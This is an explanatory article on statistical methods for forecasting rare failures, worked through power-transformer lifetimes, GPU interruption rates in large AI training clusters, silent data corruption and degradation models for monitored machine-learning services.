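# Forecasting rare failures of deployed AI systems when the cause of failure is unknown

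## What a failure forecast is, and what a known mechanism adds to it

A failure forecast is an estimate of how often, or how soon, a system in use will fail. Manufacturers need one to price a warranty or stock spare parts, and safety engineers need one before they let a machine operate near people. According to *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the forecasting methods began mainly as a tool that nineteenth-century maritime and life insurers used to set premiums. Engineers have since applied them to many things that break, and lately to artificial intelligence (AI).

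The usual difficulty in forecasting is a shortage of failures. A system has failed a few times, or not at all, during testing or a limited release. Its owner now wants to run a thousand times as many copies, or keep it running for another twenty years, and needs to know how many failures to expect. NIST describes this as a paradox, because a very reliable product yields little of the failure data needed to demonstrate its reliability. For a power transformer, engineers can also use what they know about how insulation ages. They mostly lack comparable knowledge of what causes failures in a language model or a self-driving car, so they must forecast from the record of failures alone, even when that record is empty.

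### Failures, exposure and rates

A field failure is one that occurs while a system is in real use, rather than one that testers produce. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite the example of Air Canada's chatbot, which gave inaccurate information about bereavement fares. Whether an event counts as a failure depends on what the system was supposed to do. The glossary of the engineering textbook *Reliability, Maintainability and Risk* defines failure as the end of an item's ability to perform its specified function, and describes the term as "meaningless without performance spec".

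Failure is harder to identify in a language model's output than in a pump, which has failed when it stops pumping. Pan and colleagues would count a correct answer as a failure if the model reached it by invalid reasoning, and would count it as a success if a system detected a gap in its reasoning and handed the case to a person. An analyst who scored only the final answers would count a different number of failures in the same log.

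That number means little without exposure, the amount of use in which failures could have occurred. Dividing the number by exposure gives a rate. Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, suggest measuring exposure in miles driven for a vehicle and in calls to the algorithm for AI software.

In an example from NIST, testers run 20 units. Six fail, after 10, 32, 56, 98, 122 and 181 hours. The testers remove four working units for other experiments, at 50, 100, 125 and 150 hours, and end the test at 200 hours with the other ten still working. The failed units ran for a total of 499 hours, the four removed units for 425 and the last ten for 2,000. That is six failures in 2,924 unit-hours, or about 2.05 per 1,000 unit-hours.

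Fourteen of the twenty units had not failed when observation stopped. Their lifetimes are censored, which means the testers know only that each is longer than the time observed. In *Reliability data analysis*, the statistician William Meeker recalls a long period in which many engineers thought they had to make every unit fail before they could analyse the data. Leaving out the survivors is a worse mistake. The six failed units lasted 83 hours on average, but counting the survivors' running time as well gives one failure per 487 hours.

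Leaving out exposure can also reverse a comparison. Between December 2017 and November 2019, Waymo reported 224 disengagements (occasions when a car left autonomous mode) of its test cars in California, and its competitor Zoox reported 58. Pan and colleagues divide these counts by the miles each company drove and get 0.083 disengagements per 1,000 miles for Waymo and 0.593 for Zoox, so Zoox's rate was about seven times Waymo's.

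The relative precision of an estimated failure rate depends on the number of failures observed and hardly at all on the number of units tested. The confidence interval, relative to the rate, narrows roughly with the square root of the failure count, so according to NIST, a test in which 5 of 10 units fail is more informative than one in which 2 of 1,000 fail. Memory chips fail at rates of a few parts per million per thousand hours, so an affordable test may produce no failures at all.

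### How the hazard changes with age

The figure of 2.05 per 1,000 hours treats the first hour of a unit's life and the two-hundredth as interchangeable. Often they are not. The hazard rate is the rate of failure at a given age among units that have not yet failed. If F(t) is the share of units that have failed by age t, and f(t) is the speed at which that share is growing, then

h(t) = f(t) / (1 − F(t)).

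To estimate the hourly failure rate in, say, the thirteenth month, an engineer divides the number of failures in that month by the number of units still working at its start, then by the month's 720 hours.

The hazard rate of most products, plotted against age, looks like a bathtub in cross-section. It starts high and falls for some weeks or months, because defective units fail first and leave the sound ones behind. IEEE's *Early Life*, a page on electronic components, attributes these early failures to discrete manufacturing defects rather than accumulated wear. The hazard then stays roughly flat for most of the product's useful life. Eventually it climbs as materials degrade, and engineers call this rise with age or use wear-out. However, Texas Instruments' *Reliability terminology* notes that there are rarely enough early and late failures to calibrate the whole curve for a real product.

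Simple counting works on the flat stretch, where the hazard has a constant value λ. The chance that a unit survives to age t is then e^(−λt), an old unit is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one, and a thousand units run for an hour provide the same evidence as one unit run for a thousand hours. For the twenty units above, a constant hazard of 2.05 failures per 1,000 hours implies that 69% survive to 181 hours. NIST also shows how to estimate survival with the Kaplan–Meier method, which assumes no particular curve. It multiplies together the proportions of working units that survived each successive failure, and gives 67%. The two estimates are close, but a gently rising or falling hazard would have fitted the six failures about as well.

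When units become more likely to fail as they age, observing more of them can't replace observing each one for longer. Watching a thousand new electrical transformers for one year gives a thousand unit-years of exposure but almost no information about failures in year thirty.

Strictly speaking, a hazard rate describes something that can fail only once. A self-driving car or a chat service may fail again after a repair or restart. For such repairable systems, engineers estimate how often failures recur, which Idaho National Laboratory calls a failure rate or failure frequency. Hong and colleagues observe that AI systems produce both kinds of data, with lifetimes coming mainly from the hardware and recurrent events mainly from the software.

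### When nothing has failed

A run of n trials without a failure does not make the failure probability zero. Suppose that the trials are independent and that each fails with the same probability p. The chance of n successes in a row is then (1 − p)^n. The analyst asks how large p could be before a clean record became surprising, and conventionally sets the mark of surprise at 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

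Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability after n independent trials without a failure is about 3/n. For continuous use with a constant failure rate λ, the probability of no failures in T hours is e^(−λT). Setting this to 0.05 gives an upper bound on λ of about 3/T per hour after T failure-free hours.

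Suppose a company tests a chatbot in 10,000 conversations and finds no dangerous answers. The 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of dangerous answers is then about 3 in 10,000 conversations. If the public has a million conversations a day with the chatbot, that bound allows for up to 300 dangerous answers a day. To lower the bound to one a day, the company would need to test three million conversations and find no dangerous answers.

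The true rate may be far below this upper bound, so using the bound as an estimate can make an event look more common than it is. Drug-safety specialists have found this with some side effects that surface only after a drug is on sale. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes regulatory guidance that has them use 3/n to assign these side effects a frequency. The guidance also advises against taking frequencies from spontaneous reports, the medical counterpart of a collection of AI incidents.

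*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who review medical trials, includes two questions that apply to any clean record: how thorough were the methods of detection, and how many patients did the researchers study, and for how long? If the company's reviewers catch only half of the dangerous answers, the clean record bounds only the rate of answers they would catch, so the upper bound on the total rate doubles from 3/n to 6/n. The bound also assumes that the trials are independent, and ten thousand conversations that are all variations on fifty prompts may amount to little more than fifty trials.

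### What a known mechanism adds

A failure mechanism is the process that leads from a cause to a failure, known well enough to predict how the failure rate changes with age, load or conditions. Naming the cause is not enough. Knowing the mechanism gives a forecaster several things that a failure count cannot.

One thing a known mechanism adds is the shape of the curve beyond the data. Engineers mostly fit lifetimes with either the lognormal or the Weibull distribution, and both are flexible enough that they may match a small set of failures equally well. NIST warns that the two can then give failure rates that differ by orders of magnitude when the forecast is for conditions far from those tested. The physics of the failure can sometimes settle which distribution to use, but a better fit to the same few points cannot. If a part fails at the weakest of very many similar flaws, as the insulating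 layer in a capacitor does, the mathematics of minima leads to the Weibull. If damage grows in proportion to the damage already present, as it does with a spreading crack, the logarithm of the damage is a sum of many small shocks, which leads to the lognormal.

A mechanism also identifies the variables that speed failure up, and by how much. Many electronic parts fail through chemical reactions or through the slow migration of atoms, and for these the Arrhenius equation gives the time to failure as

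t = A · exp(ΔH / kT),

where T is the absolute temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant, A is a scaling factor and ΔH is the activation energy, which depends on the mechanism and the materials. Dividing the time at a low temperature T₁ by the time at a high temperature T₂ removes A and leaves the acceleration factor, exp[(ΔH/k)(1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]. Between 25 °C and 125 °C, NIST calculates, the factor is 133 if the activation energy is 0.5 electronvolts and 17,597 if it is 1.0. So a thousand hours in a hot oven stand for about 15 years at room temperature in the one case and about 2,000 years in the other. An engineer who knew only that heat is bad for chips would have no way to choose.

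The acceleration factor justifies accelerated tests, in which engineers raise the stress so that failures come sooner. These tests assume that higher stress produces the same failures as ordinary use, only faster. Each failure mechanism has its own factor, so testers have to sort failures by mechanism before converting test times to times in ordinary use. They can also check the assumption, because if stress changes only the time scale, the lifetime distribution keeps the same shape at every stress level.

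AI developers run tests under the same name. Pan and colleagues list tests that run more task cycles, use adversarial or corrupted inputs, or impose harsh conditions such as bad weather or broken software tools. Running more task cycles only adds exposure. Adversarial inputs produce many failures, and in one laboratory study of an image classifier, the size of the disturbance helped to track the number of errors. But that relation is between attacks and errors in the laboratory, and it includes no counterpart of the activation energy that could convert failures per thousand attacks into failures per million ordinary requests.

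Finally, knowing the mechanism can justify pooling data from different units. Transformers from different years and towns can be analysed together if the same insulation ages in all of them and the analyst can adjust for how hot each has run. Without a known mechanism, the analyst has to judge whether two systems are alike enough to share a failure rate. An engineer who knows the mechanism also knows what to measure before anything breaks. Meeker gives the light output of an LED as an example, and notes that such degradation data can support strong inferences even when no unit has failed.

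### Where AI software differs

Much of this depends on wear, which doesn't affect software. The file that holds a trained model is the same after a billion requests as after one, although the chips that run it do age. Hong and colleagues note that an AI model's performance can still deteriorate after deployment as conditions change. These changes happen in the world around the model, and the model's age doesn't indicate how quickly they will occur.

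Developers also cannot assume that testing and repair will eventually remove every error. Conventional software-reliability models assume that this process brings reliability ever closer to 1, but Hong and colleagues doubt that this holds for AI, because some errors may be intrinsic to the algorithm and impossible to remove. They point to a 1990 model by Bastani and Chen in which one stream of failures dwindles over time and another continues at a fixed rate.

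Copies of a model share every fault. Suppose two hardware units each have a 1% chance of failing, and either can do the job alone. If they fail independently, both fail together once in 10,000 times. Two copies of the same model, given the same input, may fail together nearly every time either fails, so the joint probability stays near 1%. Pan and colleagues cite recent experiments in which AI agents built on one model showed strong co-failure, so their reliabilities can't be multiplied as if they were separate machines. Shared faults also make failures cluster, so failure counts vary more than they would if failures were independent and occurred at a constant rate, which is called overdispersion. An advantage of identical copies is that they have no manufacturing variation, so a test of one copy is a test of them all.

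Updates replace the system under study. Suppose a developer changes a chatbot every week and logs 10,000 failure-free conversations with each version. Strictly, at most 10,000 conversations count as evidence about the current version, so the upper bound on its failure rate never falls below 3 in 10,000, however many years the service runs. Pan and colleagues therefore want developers to document each change of model, prompt or tool and to retest whatever it affects. Using evidence from older versions requires an argument that the changes did not affect the failure rate, which is hard to make without something close to a mechanism.

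A capacitor faces only a few stresses (heat, voltage, humidity and vibration), and engineers can measure all of them, but a language model may receive any sentence and a self-driving car may encounter any street scene. Hong and colleagues treat the training data as part of what defines an AI system's operating environment, so an object missing from those data lies outside the environment the developers built the system for. Nobody can list all such objects in advance. A bound from the rule of three therefore covers only requests of the kind that the testers sampled, and it no longer applies under distribution shift, a change in the inputs or conditions from those on which developers built or tested the system.

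### Causes found only afterwards

Lacking a mechanism can mean two different things. Sometimes nobody can explain a failure even in retrospect. The model gave a wrong answer, and the engineers find no reason except that its weights produced one. In other cases, investigators may reconstruct the cause, but only after the failure has happened. Pan and colleagues imagine a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents it as current, and a technician accepts it and does the wrong thing, though no single component appears to have failed. This explains the failure, but it would not have let anyone predict how many consultations in a thousand would end that way.

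Knowing causes of this sort still improves a forecast, because the analyst can split the failure count by cause. Suppose an inspection traced four of the six failures in the twenty-unit test to a bad solder joint. The failure rate from solder is then 1.37 per 1,000 hours and the rate from everything else is 0.68, so the forecast drops to 0.68 if a redesign eliminates the bad joint. The analyst can't split a count of unexplained failures this way. But neither kind of count is enough to extend a curve past the data or calculate an acceleration factor.

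Collections of AI incidents mostly contain failures that were explained afterwards. Hong and colleagues reviewed 126 entries in the AI Incident Database, which gathers news reports, and judged 72 to be reliability failures, 29 of which involved death or injury. The causes they extracted included prediction errors, poor data, model bias and adversarial attacks. The amount of system use that produced these 72 failures is unknown, so Pan and colleagues would use such narratives to classify causes but not to estimate a failure rate.

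### How many, how soon, and of what kind

The expected number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by future exposure. At 2.05 per 1,000 hours, another 10,000 unit-hours of the twenty-unit product should bring 20 or 21 failures. Even if that rate were exactly right, the count would vary by chance, and the 95% prediction interval (the range meant to contain the future count with 95% probability) would run from 12 to 30. But six failures only narrow the rate to between about 0.75 and 4.5 per 1,000 hours, so the interval should run from fewer than ten failures to more than forty. This forecast also depends on the hazard staying constant.

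When even one failure would be intolerable, the useful forecast is how soon the first one will come. If each request has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, a service that handles a million requests a day has a 63% chance of at least one failure on its first day. A service that handles 10,000 a day reaches a 50% chance after about ten weeks. This calculation is simple because every request carries the same risk. If a few unusual requests carry most of the risk, the date of the first failure depends on the riskiest ones, and forecasters use extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, with tools such as the generalized Pareto distribution.

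Neither calculation helps predict whether a new kind of failure will appear. Even good physical models have this limit, since a model of how insulation ages covers only insulation. Meeker reports large gaps between manufacturers' predictions from design models and what happens in the field, which he often traces to failure modes that nobody anticipated. He adds that statistical methods can forecast the additional warranty costs once someone has identified the new problem.

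## Power transformers and AI chips: forecasting wear-out from lifetimes

High-voltage transformers can run for decades, but an unexpected failure is expensive and occasionally ends in an explosion. In *Prediction of Remaining Life of Power Transformers* (2009), Hong, Meeker and McCalley forecast how many of one energy company's transformers would fail over the following ten years. Engineers know why transformers wear out, but only 62 of the 710 transformers on record had failed by March 2008, when the data end.

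### Records that begin in 1980

The other 648 transformers were still working, so their lifetimes are censored, meaning that their full length is not yet known. The data are also left-truncated, because they leave out transformers that failed before the company began careful record-keeping in 1980. Of the 710 transformers in the data, 441 were already in place by then. A transformer installed in 1950 that failed in 1970 is missing from the data, so the 1950 transformers that do appear all lasted at least 30 years. Nobody knows how many are missing. An analyst who treated the survivors as a fair sample of everything installed in 1950 would overestimate how long transformers last.

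Hong and colleagues corrected for both gaps in the likelihood, which measures how probable the observed data are under a given lifetime curve. Each transformer contributes one factor, where F(t) is again the share of units that have failed by age t and f(t) is its rate of growth:

| Transformer | Factor |
|---|---|
| Installed after 1980, failed at age t | f(t) |
| Installed after 1980, still working at age c | 1 − F(c) |
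| Aged τ when records began, failed at age t | f(t) / [1 − F(τ)] |
| Aged τ when records began, still working at age c | [1 − F(c)] / [1 − F(τ)] |

Dividing by 1 − F(τ) makes the factor conditional on survival to age τ, because a transformer that failed before then would not be in the data. For a transformer installed in 1960 and still working in 2008, the factor is the probability of reaching age 48 given that it had already reached 20. Fitting the curve means finding the parameter values that maximize the product of all these factors.

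### The Weibull curve

For the lifetime curve they chose the Weibull distribution,

F(t) = 1 − exp[−(t/η)^β].

The scale parameter η is the age by which 63% of units have failed. The shape parameter β determines how the hazard changes with age, because the hazard rate is

h(t) = (β/η)(t/η)^(β−1).

If β is 1, the hazard is constant. Above 1 it rises with age, which is wear-out, and below 1 it falls. (Researchers have fitted the same curve to AI agents, with the length of a task in place of age.)

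One manufacturer, coded MA, supplied 46 of the transformers, all installed after 1990, so truncation does not affect them. The analysis includes six failures from this group. The best fit has η = 18.4 years (standard error 1.6) and β = 5.8 (standard error 1.8), which gives a hazard of about 1.7% a year at age 10 and 12% a year at age 15. The estimate of β is more than two and a half standard errors above 1, so even six failures are fair evidence that these transformers wear out.

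The chance that a transformer alive at 10 years fails by 15 is

[F(15) − F(10)] / [1 − F(10)] = (0.263 − 0.028) / (1 − 0.028) ≈ 0.24.

For a transformer alive at 15, the chance of failing by 20 is 0.73. A constant hazard would make the two chances equal.

### What the ageing of insulation contributes

Special paper insulates a transformer's windings. The paper degrades chemically over the years, at a rate that depends mainly on temperature. The transformer usually fails when the voltage across some spot exceeds what the weakened paper can withstand. This knowledge influenced the forecast before anyone fitted a curve.

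Seven transformers, three of them made by MA, had failed within five years of installation. With these included, the fitted hazard was roughly constant. Hong and colleagues believed that the seven had manufacturing defects, so they treated each as censored at the age it failed, counting it only as evidence that the insulation had lasted that long. That is why MA has nine failures in the company's records but six in the analysis. They could not have justified this step from the lifetimes alone, and it greatly changes the forecast, since with a constant hazard the predicted failure rate would stay at today's level. The step also assumes that no defective transformers remain in service, which is a safer assumption for old units than for recent ones.

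They overruled the data a second time for a manufacturer coded MD. Of its 28 transformers, 27 dated from before 1980, and the best fit gave β = 0.51, which would mean that transformers became less likely to fail as they aged. They attributed this to the extreme truncation, dropped MD's units from the fitting, and forecast the surviving ones using curves from the other manufacturers. An analyst who didn't know the failure mechanism would have had no reason to prefer those curves.

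Engineers also told the researchers that manufacturers had overbuilt the older transformers, some of which had been running since the 1930s, and had later cut costs under competition. The researchers therefore split the fleet at 1987. The hazard rises slowly in the old group (β of about 2) and steeply in the new one (β of about 5).

The choice of the Weibull matters most beyond the observed ages. The main alternative is the lognormal, under which the logarithm of lifetime follows a bell curve. An analyst could choose a lognormal that agrees exactly with MA's Weibull at 10 and 15 years. At 12.5 years, the Weibull has 10.0% of transformers failed and the lognormal 11.4%, a difference too small to detect with six failures. But for a transformer still working at 15 years, the Weibull gives a 73% chance of failure by 20 and the lognormal only 47%. By 25 years, one in 400 of the original transformers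 is still working under the Weibull, and one in six under the lognormal.

The Weibull fitted the company's data somewhat better, but the stronger argument for it is physical. A transformer's insulation, like a capacitor's, could fail in many places, and the transformer fails as soon as one of them does. This argument is not conclusive, because transformer paper degrades chemically, and *Predicting the Number of Future Events* (Tian, Meng and colleagues, 2020) lists chemical degradation among the processes that lead to a lognormal. Tian, Meng and colleagues' example of a chain suggests how both can be true. Each link's lifetime may be lognormal, but the chain breaks as soon as one link does, and in practice a Weibull describes the chain's lifetime better. They note that analysts who have no such argument often choose the Weibull because it predicts more failures than the lognormal.

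When Hong and colleagues reran their ten-year forecast with a lognormal distribution, the forecast for the old group hardly changed. The forecast for the new group changed more, partly because ten more years would take those transformers further beyond the ages already observed.

Although the wear-out mechanism was known, forecasts for individual transformers were often too wide to decide when to replace one. Temperature controls how fast the insulating paper ages, but the researchers had no record of how hot or how heavily loaded each transformer had run. They recommended using the forecasts to rank transformers for inspection. For the transformers at greatest risk, the company could install monitors that detect gases dissolved in the oil, and forecast from those signals rather than from age alone.

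### From single transformers to a fleet forecast

The forecaster calculates each surviving transformer's chance of failing within the period, as above, and adds up the chances to get the expected number of failures in the whole fleet. If the failures are independent, their number follows a Poisson-binomial distribution, which allows each transformer's chance, p, to differ with its age and design. The variance of this distribution is the sum of p(1 − p) over all the transformers.

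MA had 37 transformers still in service. Suppose all of them were ten years old. The expected number of failures over five years would be 37 × 0.24, or about 9, and the count would fall between 4 and 14 with 95% probability if chance were the only source of error. This naive interval is too narrow because the fitted curve is also uncertain. If η is one standard error higher than the estimate, each transformer's chance of failure drops to 0.16 and the expected count to 6. If η is one standard error lower, they rise to 0.38 and 14.

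Tian and colleagues proved that this problem persists however large the fleet is. In a fleet a hundred times larger, the random scatter in the number of failures is about ten times larger. The error in the estimated failure probability is ten times smaller, but it applies to a hundred times as many units, so the resulting error in the expected count is also ten times larger. The two sources of error therefore stay in the same proportion, and the naive interval still accounts for only one of them.

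Calibration uses simulation to widen the interval. The usual tool is the bootstrap, in which an analyst repeats the fit on many artificial variants of the data to see how much the result changes. Only 9% of the transformers had failed, so ordinary resampling could produce variants with too few failures to fit. Hong and colleagues instead refitted the model many times, giving every transformer a new random weight each time. For each refit, they simulated a future failure count from the original model and recorded its percentile in the refitted model's forecast. If the fitted curve were exact, 5% of the simulated counts would fall below the 5th percentile and 5% above the 95th. Because the curve is uncertain, more of them fall at the extremes. The analyst therefore finds the percentiles that actually cut off 5% of the counts at each end, which might be the 1st and the 99th, and uses those percentiles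 of the original forecast as the limits of the interval.

How much this widens an interval depends on how many failures there are and how far the forecast extrapolates. The table gives 90% prediction intervals for three examples that Tian and colleagues worked through. The intervals in the last column come from a related bootstrap method that averages the forecasts from all the refits.

| Product and forecast period | Failures so far | Naive interval | Bootstrap interval |
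|---|---|---|---|
| An unnamed product, next 12 months | 80 of 10,000 | 23 to 42 | 20 to 47 |
| Aircraft-engine bearing cages, next 300 hours of service | 6 of 1,703 | 2 to 9 | 1 to 12 |
| Steam-generator tubes in nuclear plants, next 7 years | 8 of 20,000 | 138 to 180 | 28 to 4,343 |

The steam-generator forecast extrapolates from three years of inspections to ten years. Its naive interval looks precise only because the calculation ignores the uncertainty in a curve fitted to eight cracks. The calibration method could not produce a usable interval for these data, and another bootstrap variant gave an upper limit of 1,890. Tian and colleagues consider such upper limits useful mainly as a warning of how uncertain the forecast is.

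Even a calibrated interval assumes that the chosen distribution is correct, and only later failures can test that assumption properly. Hong and colleagues had too few failures to set some aside, so they moved the starting date back to 1994 and compared the model's predictions up to 2007 with the actual failures. The two agreed reasonably well, but they had fitted the model to those same failures, so the agreement doesn't show that it can predict new ones. As they were finishing, they learned that a transformer the model had placed at high risk had recently failed, which is encouraging but only one case.

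### Usage records and groups with few failures

Calendar age is a poor measure of wear when some units are used much more heavily than others. *Statistical Analysis of Modern Reliability Data* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes a forecast for Product D2, an office machine similar to a high-end copier. Each machine reported its weekly use over a network. In 70 weeks, 69 of 1,800 machines failed, which left 1,731 at risk.

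The model replaces age with cumulative exposure,

u(t) = ∫₀ᵗ [R(s)/R₀]^b ds,

where R(s) is the machine's rate of use at time s, R₀ is a typical rate and b measures how strongly use matters. If b is 1, a machine used at twice the typical rate accumulates two weeks of exposure every week. A machine fails when its exposure reaches a threshold, and the thresholds vary among machines according to a Weibull distribution.

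The forecaster must then predict how heavily customers will use the machines. Wang and colleagues describe a second model that estimates each machine's starting level and trend of use, simulates many possible futures from them, and averages the resulting chances of failure. The forecaster then calculates the total for the 1,731 machines in the same way as for the transformers. This method doesn't require knowing which part wears out, as long as use drives failure and someone records it, but any error in the predicted use will affect the forecast.

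When some groups have few failures, fitting each group separately gives wild estimates, but fitting one curve to all of them hides real differences. Lewis-Beck, Tian and Meeker (2021), in *Prediction of Future Failures for Heterogeneous Reliability Field Data*, used a hierarchical model instead. It gives each group its own Weibull parameters and treats them as draws from a common distribution, which is estimated at the same time. A group's curve depends largely on its own data if it has many failures, and is closer to the average if it has few. The model can even make a forecast for a group with no failures. In simulations, intervals for single groups could perform poorly when there were very few failures, but improved once each group had about ten.

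They applied it to 300 steam-generator tubes at three nuclear plants, 11 of which had cracked. They used knowledge of the mechanism to set a prior, which states which parameter values are plausible before seeing the data. Cracking of this kind is a wear-out process, so β should be above 1. Adding this information raised the forecast, and the increase was larger the further ahead they looked.

They also had later data against which to check some of their forecasts. Backblaze, a cloud-backup company, publishes daily records of its hard drives. Lewis-Beck and colleagues fitted drives of many models using data up to March 2016 and then forecast failures week by week for 26 weeks. Because some new drives are defective and the rest eventually wear out, they combined two Weibull curves:

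F(t) = 1 − [1 − πF₁(t)][1 − F₂(t)].

Here π is the share of drives with a defect, F₁ describes failures from the defect, and F₂ describes wear-out. For the two drive models presented in detail, the 95% intervals contained the observed failures. For another model, the forecast was far too low during the first ten weeks, possibly because of a bad batch or unrecorded conditions in the storage facility. The test was also easier than a real six-month forecast, because it used weekly updates of the number of drives in service, and Backblaze was retiring drives in large numbers.

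A second check by Lewis-Beck and colleagues gave less favourable results. They forecast monthly warranty returns during 2017 for a product sold in the United States and Canada, using two models of how returns vary with the seasons. In the largest group of customers, which had more than 2,500 returns on record, the better model's 95% intervals contained 19 of 24 monthly counts, and the other model's contained 15. Accurate 95% intervals would have missed one or two. The transformer forecast suffers from a shortage of recorded failures, but that was not the problem here. Both models predicted too few returns in June and July, and Lewis-Beck and colleagues suggest that customers may have reported some failures late.

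### Failure rates of AI accelerators

The chips that train and run AI models, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), are the part of an AI system that wears out. But companies' published figures mostly count interruptions to a training job and omit the ages of the chips that failed, so forecasters cannot fit a Weibull distribution to them as they can for transformers. Some interruptions also come from faults that clear when the server reboots, and the chip keeps working. Forecasters therefore usually divide the number of interruptions by exposure and treat the hazard as constant.

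The best-known count comes from Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 language model. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) lists the figures from that report as 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. At that rate of one interruption per 50,700 GPU-hours, a single GPU would run for nearly six years, on average, before it or something associated with it stopped the job. Hardware caused 78% of the interruptions.

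A newer Meta paper, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs. If each server holds eight GPUs, that is one interruption per 83,000 GPU-hours, a rate about 40% lower than Llama 3's. Scaling up the Llama 3 rate would have given a forecast of one interruption every 1.6 hours, whereas the actual interval was about 2.6 hours.

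The causes of interruptions also changed. Faulty GPU computation had been the leading cause, but it fell to 7.4% of interruptions after Meta's engineers fixed specific faults and isolated malfunctioning GPUs. The memory attached to the GPUs became the largest cause, at 22.9%. Hardware as a whole still accounted for 78%.

Other operators' figures also reflect how they manage their hardware. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a cluster of thousands of GPUs where operators cut the daily hardware failure rate from 2% to 0.1% by tackling recurring faults. They also screened out suspect machines before large runs. *SIGMA* (2025) reports frequent disruptions when teams train on newly introduced accelerators. These examples resemble the early part of the bathtub curve, where the hazard is falling, and give no estimate of when it will start to rise with age.

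### Why larger clusters stop more often

Most large training jobs are synchronous, which means that all the GPUs must work in step and one failure stops them all. Suppose that each of N components fails independently at a constant rate λ, and so survives for time t with probability e^(−λt). The chance that all of them survive is

(e^(−λt))^N = e^(−Nλt).

The job therefore fails at a rate of Nλ, and the average time between failures is 1/(Nλ), so doubling the cluster halves that time. If every network link lasted five years on average, a cluster with 100,000 links would lose one about every 26 minutes, which matches an estimate of under half an hour in *MCCL* (2026). *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites a similar estimate of one failure roughly every 30 minutes on 100,000 GPUs.

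Salpekar and colleagues put the interval between failures at 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs. Scaling up the rate from their 32,000-GPU job, again with eight GPUs per server, would give about 50 minutes, so their figure implies nearly three times as many failures per server at the larger size. The formula assumes that λ stays the same as the cluster grows, but it may change because a cluster of this size spans several buildings, which adds network equipment, and may use newer hardware and software.

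Salpekar and colleagues found that restarting a whole job on 100,000 GPUs took up to 10 minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, that leaves 8 minutes, or 44% of the time, for training. With a failure every 50 minutes, the figure would be 80%. They redesigned the system so that only the group of GPUs containing the failure restarts while the others continue, and estimate that this raises effective training time from 44% to 80%. *AIReSim* (2026) presents a simulator that helps operators decide how many spare servers to keep and can handle failures that do not arrive at a constant rate.

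Failures are also less independent than the formula assumes. In the 32,000-GPU job, one firmware bug disabled a growing number of storage drives. Another 37 interruptions, involving numerical errors or corrupted data, came from seven of roughly 4,000 servers. If every server had been equally likely to cause them, nearly all 37 would have come from different servers. Removing those seven would lower the forecast far more than removing seven average servers, and a prediction interval that assumed independence would be too narrow.

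### Silent data corruption

Interruption counts include only detected faults, so they can miss silent data corruption, in which a chip produces a wrong result without any sign of an error. Error-correcting codes protect data in memory, but a fault in an unprotected part of the chip's logic can bypass them. The job continues, and later calculations use the wrong result. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), even small deviations can compound over the many updates of a training run and may degrade the finished model.

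Engineers usually discover a fault through the damage it causes. In one case that Salpekar and colleagues describe, the values of 32 consecutive parameters in a two-trillion-parameter model suddenly jumped by more than ten million. The engineers worked out which server had held those parameters and tested it. Such investigations took between several hours and several days. Corruption that made the model only slightly worse might never have prompted an investigation.

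The published frequencies therefore count only the corruptions that were detected. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) cites reports that silent data corruption accounted for 1.4% of Llama 3's unexpected interruptions, or about six, and occurred every week or two in the training of Google's Gemini models. The share was 5.5% in Meta's 32,000-GPU job, but that figure also includes other numerical errors, and better detection would raise the share even if the chips had not changed.

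Fault-injection experiments estimate the damage a fault would do once it occurs. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) introduced faults during training and found that the effect depends on which bit changes, and in which operation and stage of training. A forecast also needs the rate at which faults occur in chips in service, which these experiments cannot supply.

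One way to estimate that rate is to test servers directly. Meta's engineers built a version of the training process that should give identical results every time, ran it repeatedly on individual servers, and looked for servers whose results differed. They know the exposure because they choose which servers to test and for how long, so even if no results differ, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the rate. But according to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), silent data corruption usually comes from a latent defect that corrupts results only under certain conditions, or after enough stress over the hardware's life. A server with such a defect can pass the test today, so the bound applies only to the calculations tested and to chips at their present age.

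## Machine-learning services in operation: forecasting from monitoring data

Hong and colleagues recommended forecasting failures of the riskiest transformers from the gases dissolved in their oil rather than from age alone. Engineers call this approach prognostics. They measure a signal that worsens as a unit nears failure and use it to forecast how much time is left. Operators of machine-learning services already record many signals that might work for this, such as error rates, response times and memory use.

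### How long until a signal reaches its limit

*What Quality Engineers Need to Know about Degradation Models* (Clark, Min and colleagues, 2025) describes a laboratory test of 15 telecommunications lasers. Over time, a laser needs more current to keep its light output constant, and the testers count it as failed once the current has risen by 10%. This is a soft failure, meaning that the unit has reached a preset limit but may still work. As with Meeker's LEDs, the measurements are informative even if no laser has reached the limit.

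The standard model treats the signal as a random walk with a steady drift:

D(t) = μt + σB(t).

Here μ is the average speed of deterioration, σ sets the size of the fluctuations, and B(t) is a Wiener process, a continuous random walk whose change over any period of length t follows a bell curve with variance t. According to *Modeling dependent degradation data considering inherent causal relationships for reliability analysis* (2026), a Wiener process suits signals that fluctuate as they worsen, while the main alternatives require damage never to decrease. The Wiener process is the natural choice for a monitored service because error rates rise and fall from week to week.

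The unit fails when D(t) first reaches its threshold. If the signal is now a distance a below the threshold, the remaining life T follows an inverse Gaussian distribution with mean a/μ and variance aσ²/μ³. The chance of failure within time t is

P(T ≤ t) = Φ[(μt − a)/(σ√t)] + e^(2μa/σ²) · Φ[−(μt + a)/(σ√t)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The first term is the chance that the signal is above the threshold at time t. The second adds the cases in which it crossed earlier and has since dipped back below.

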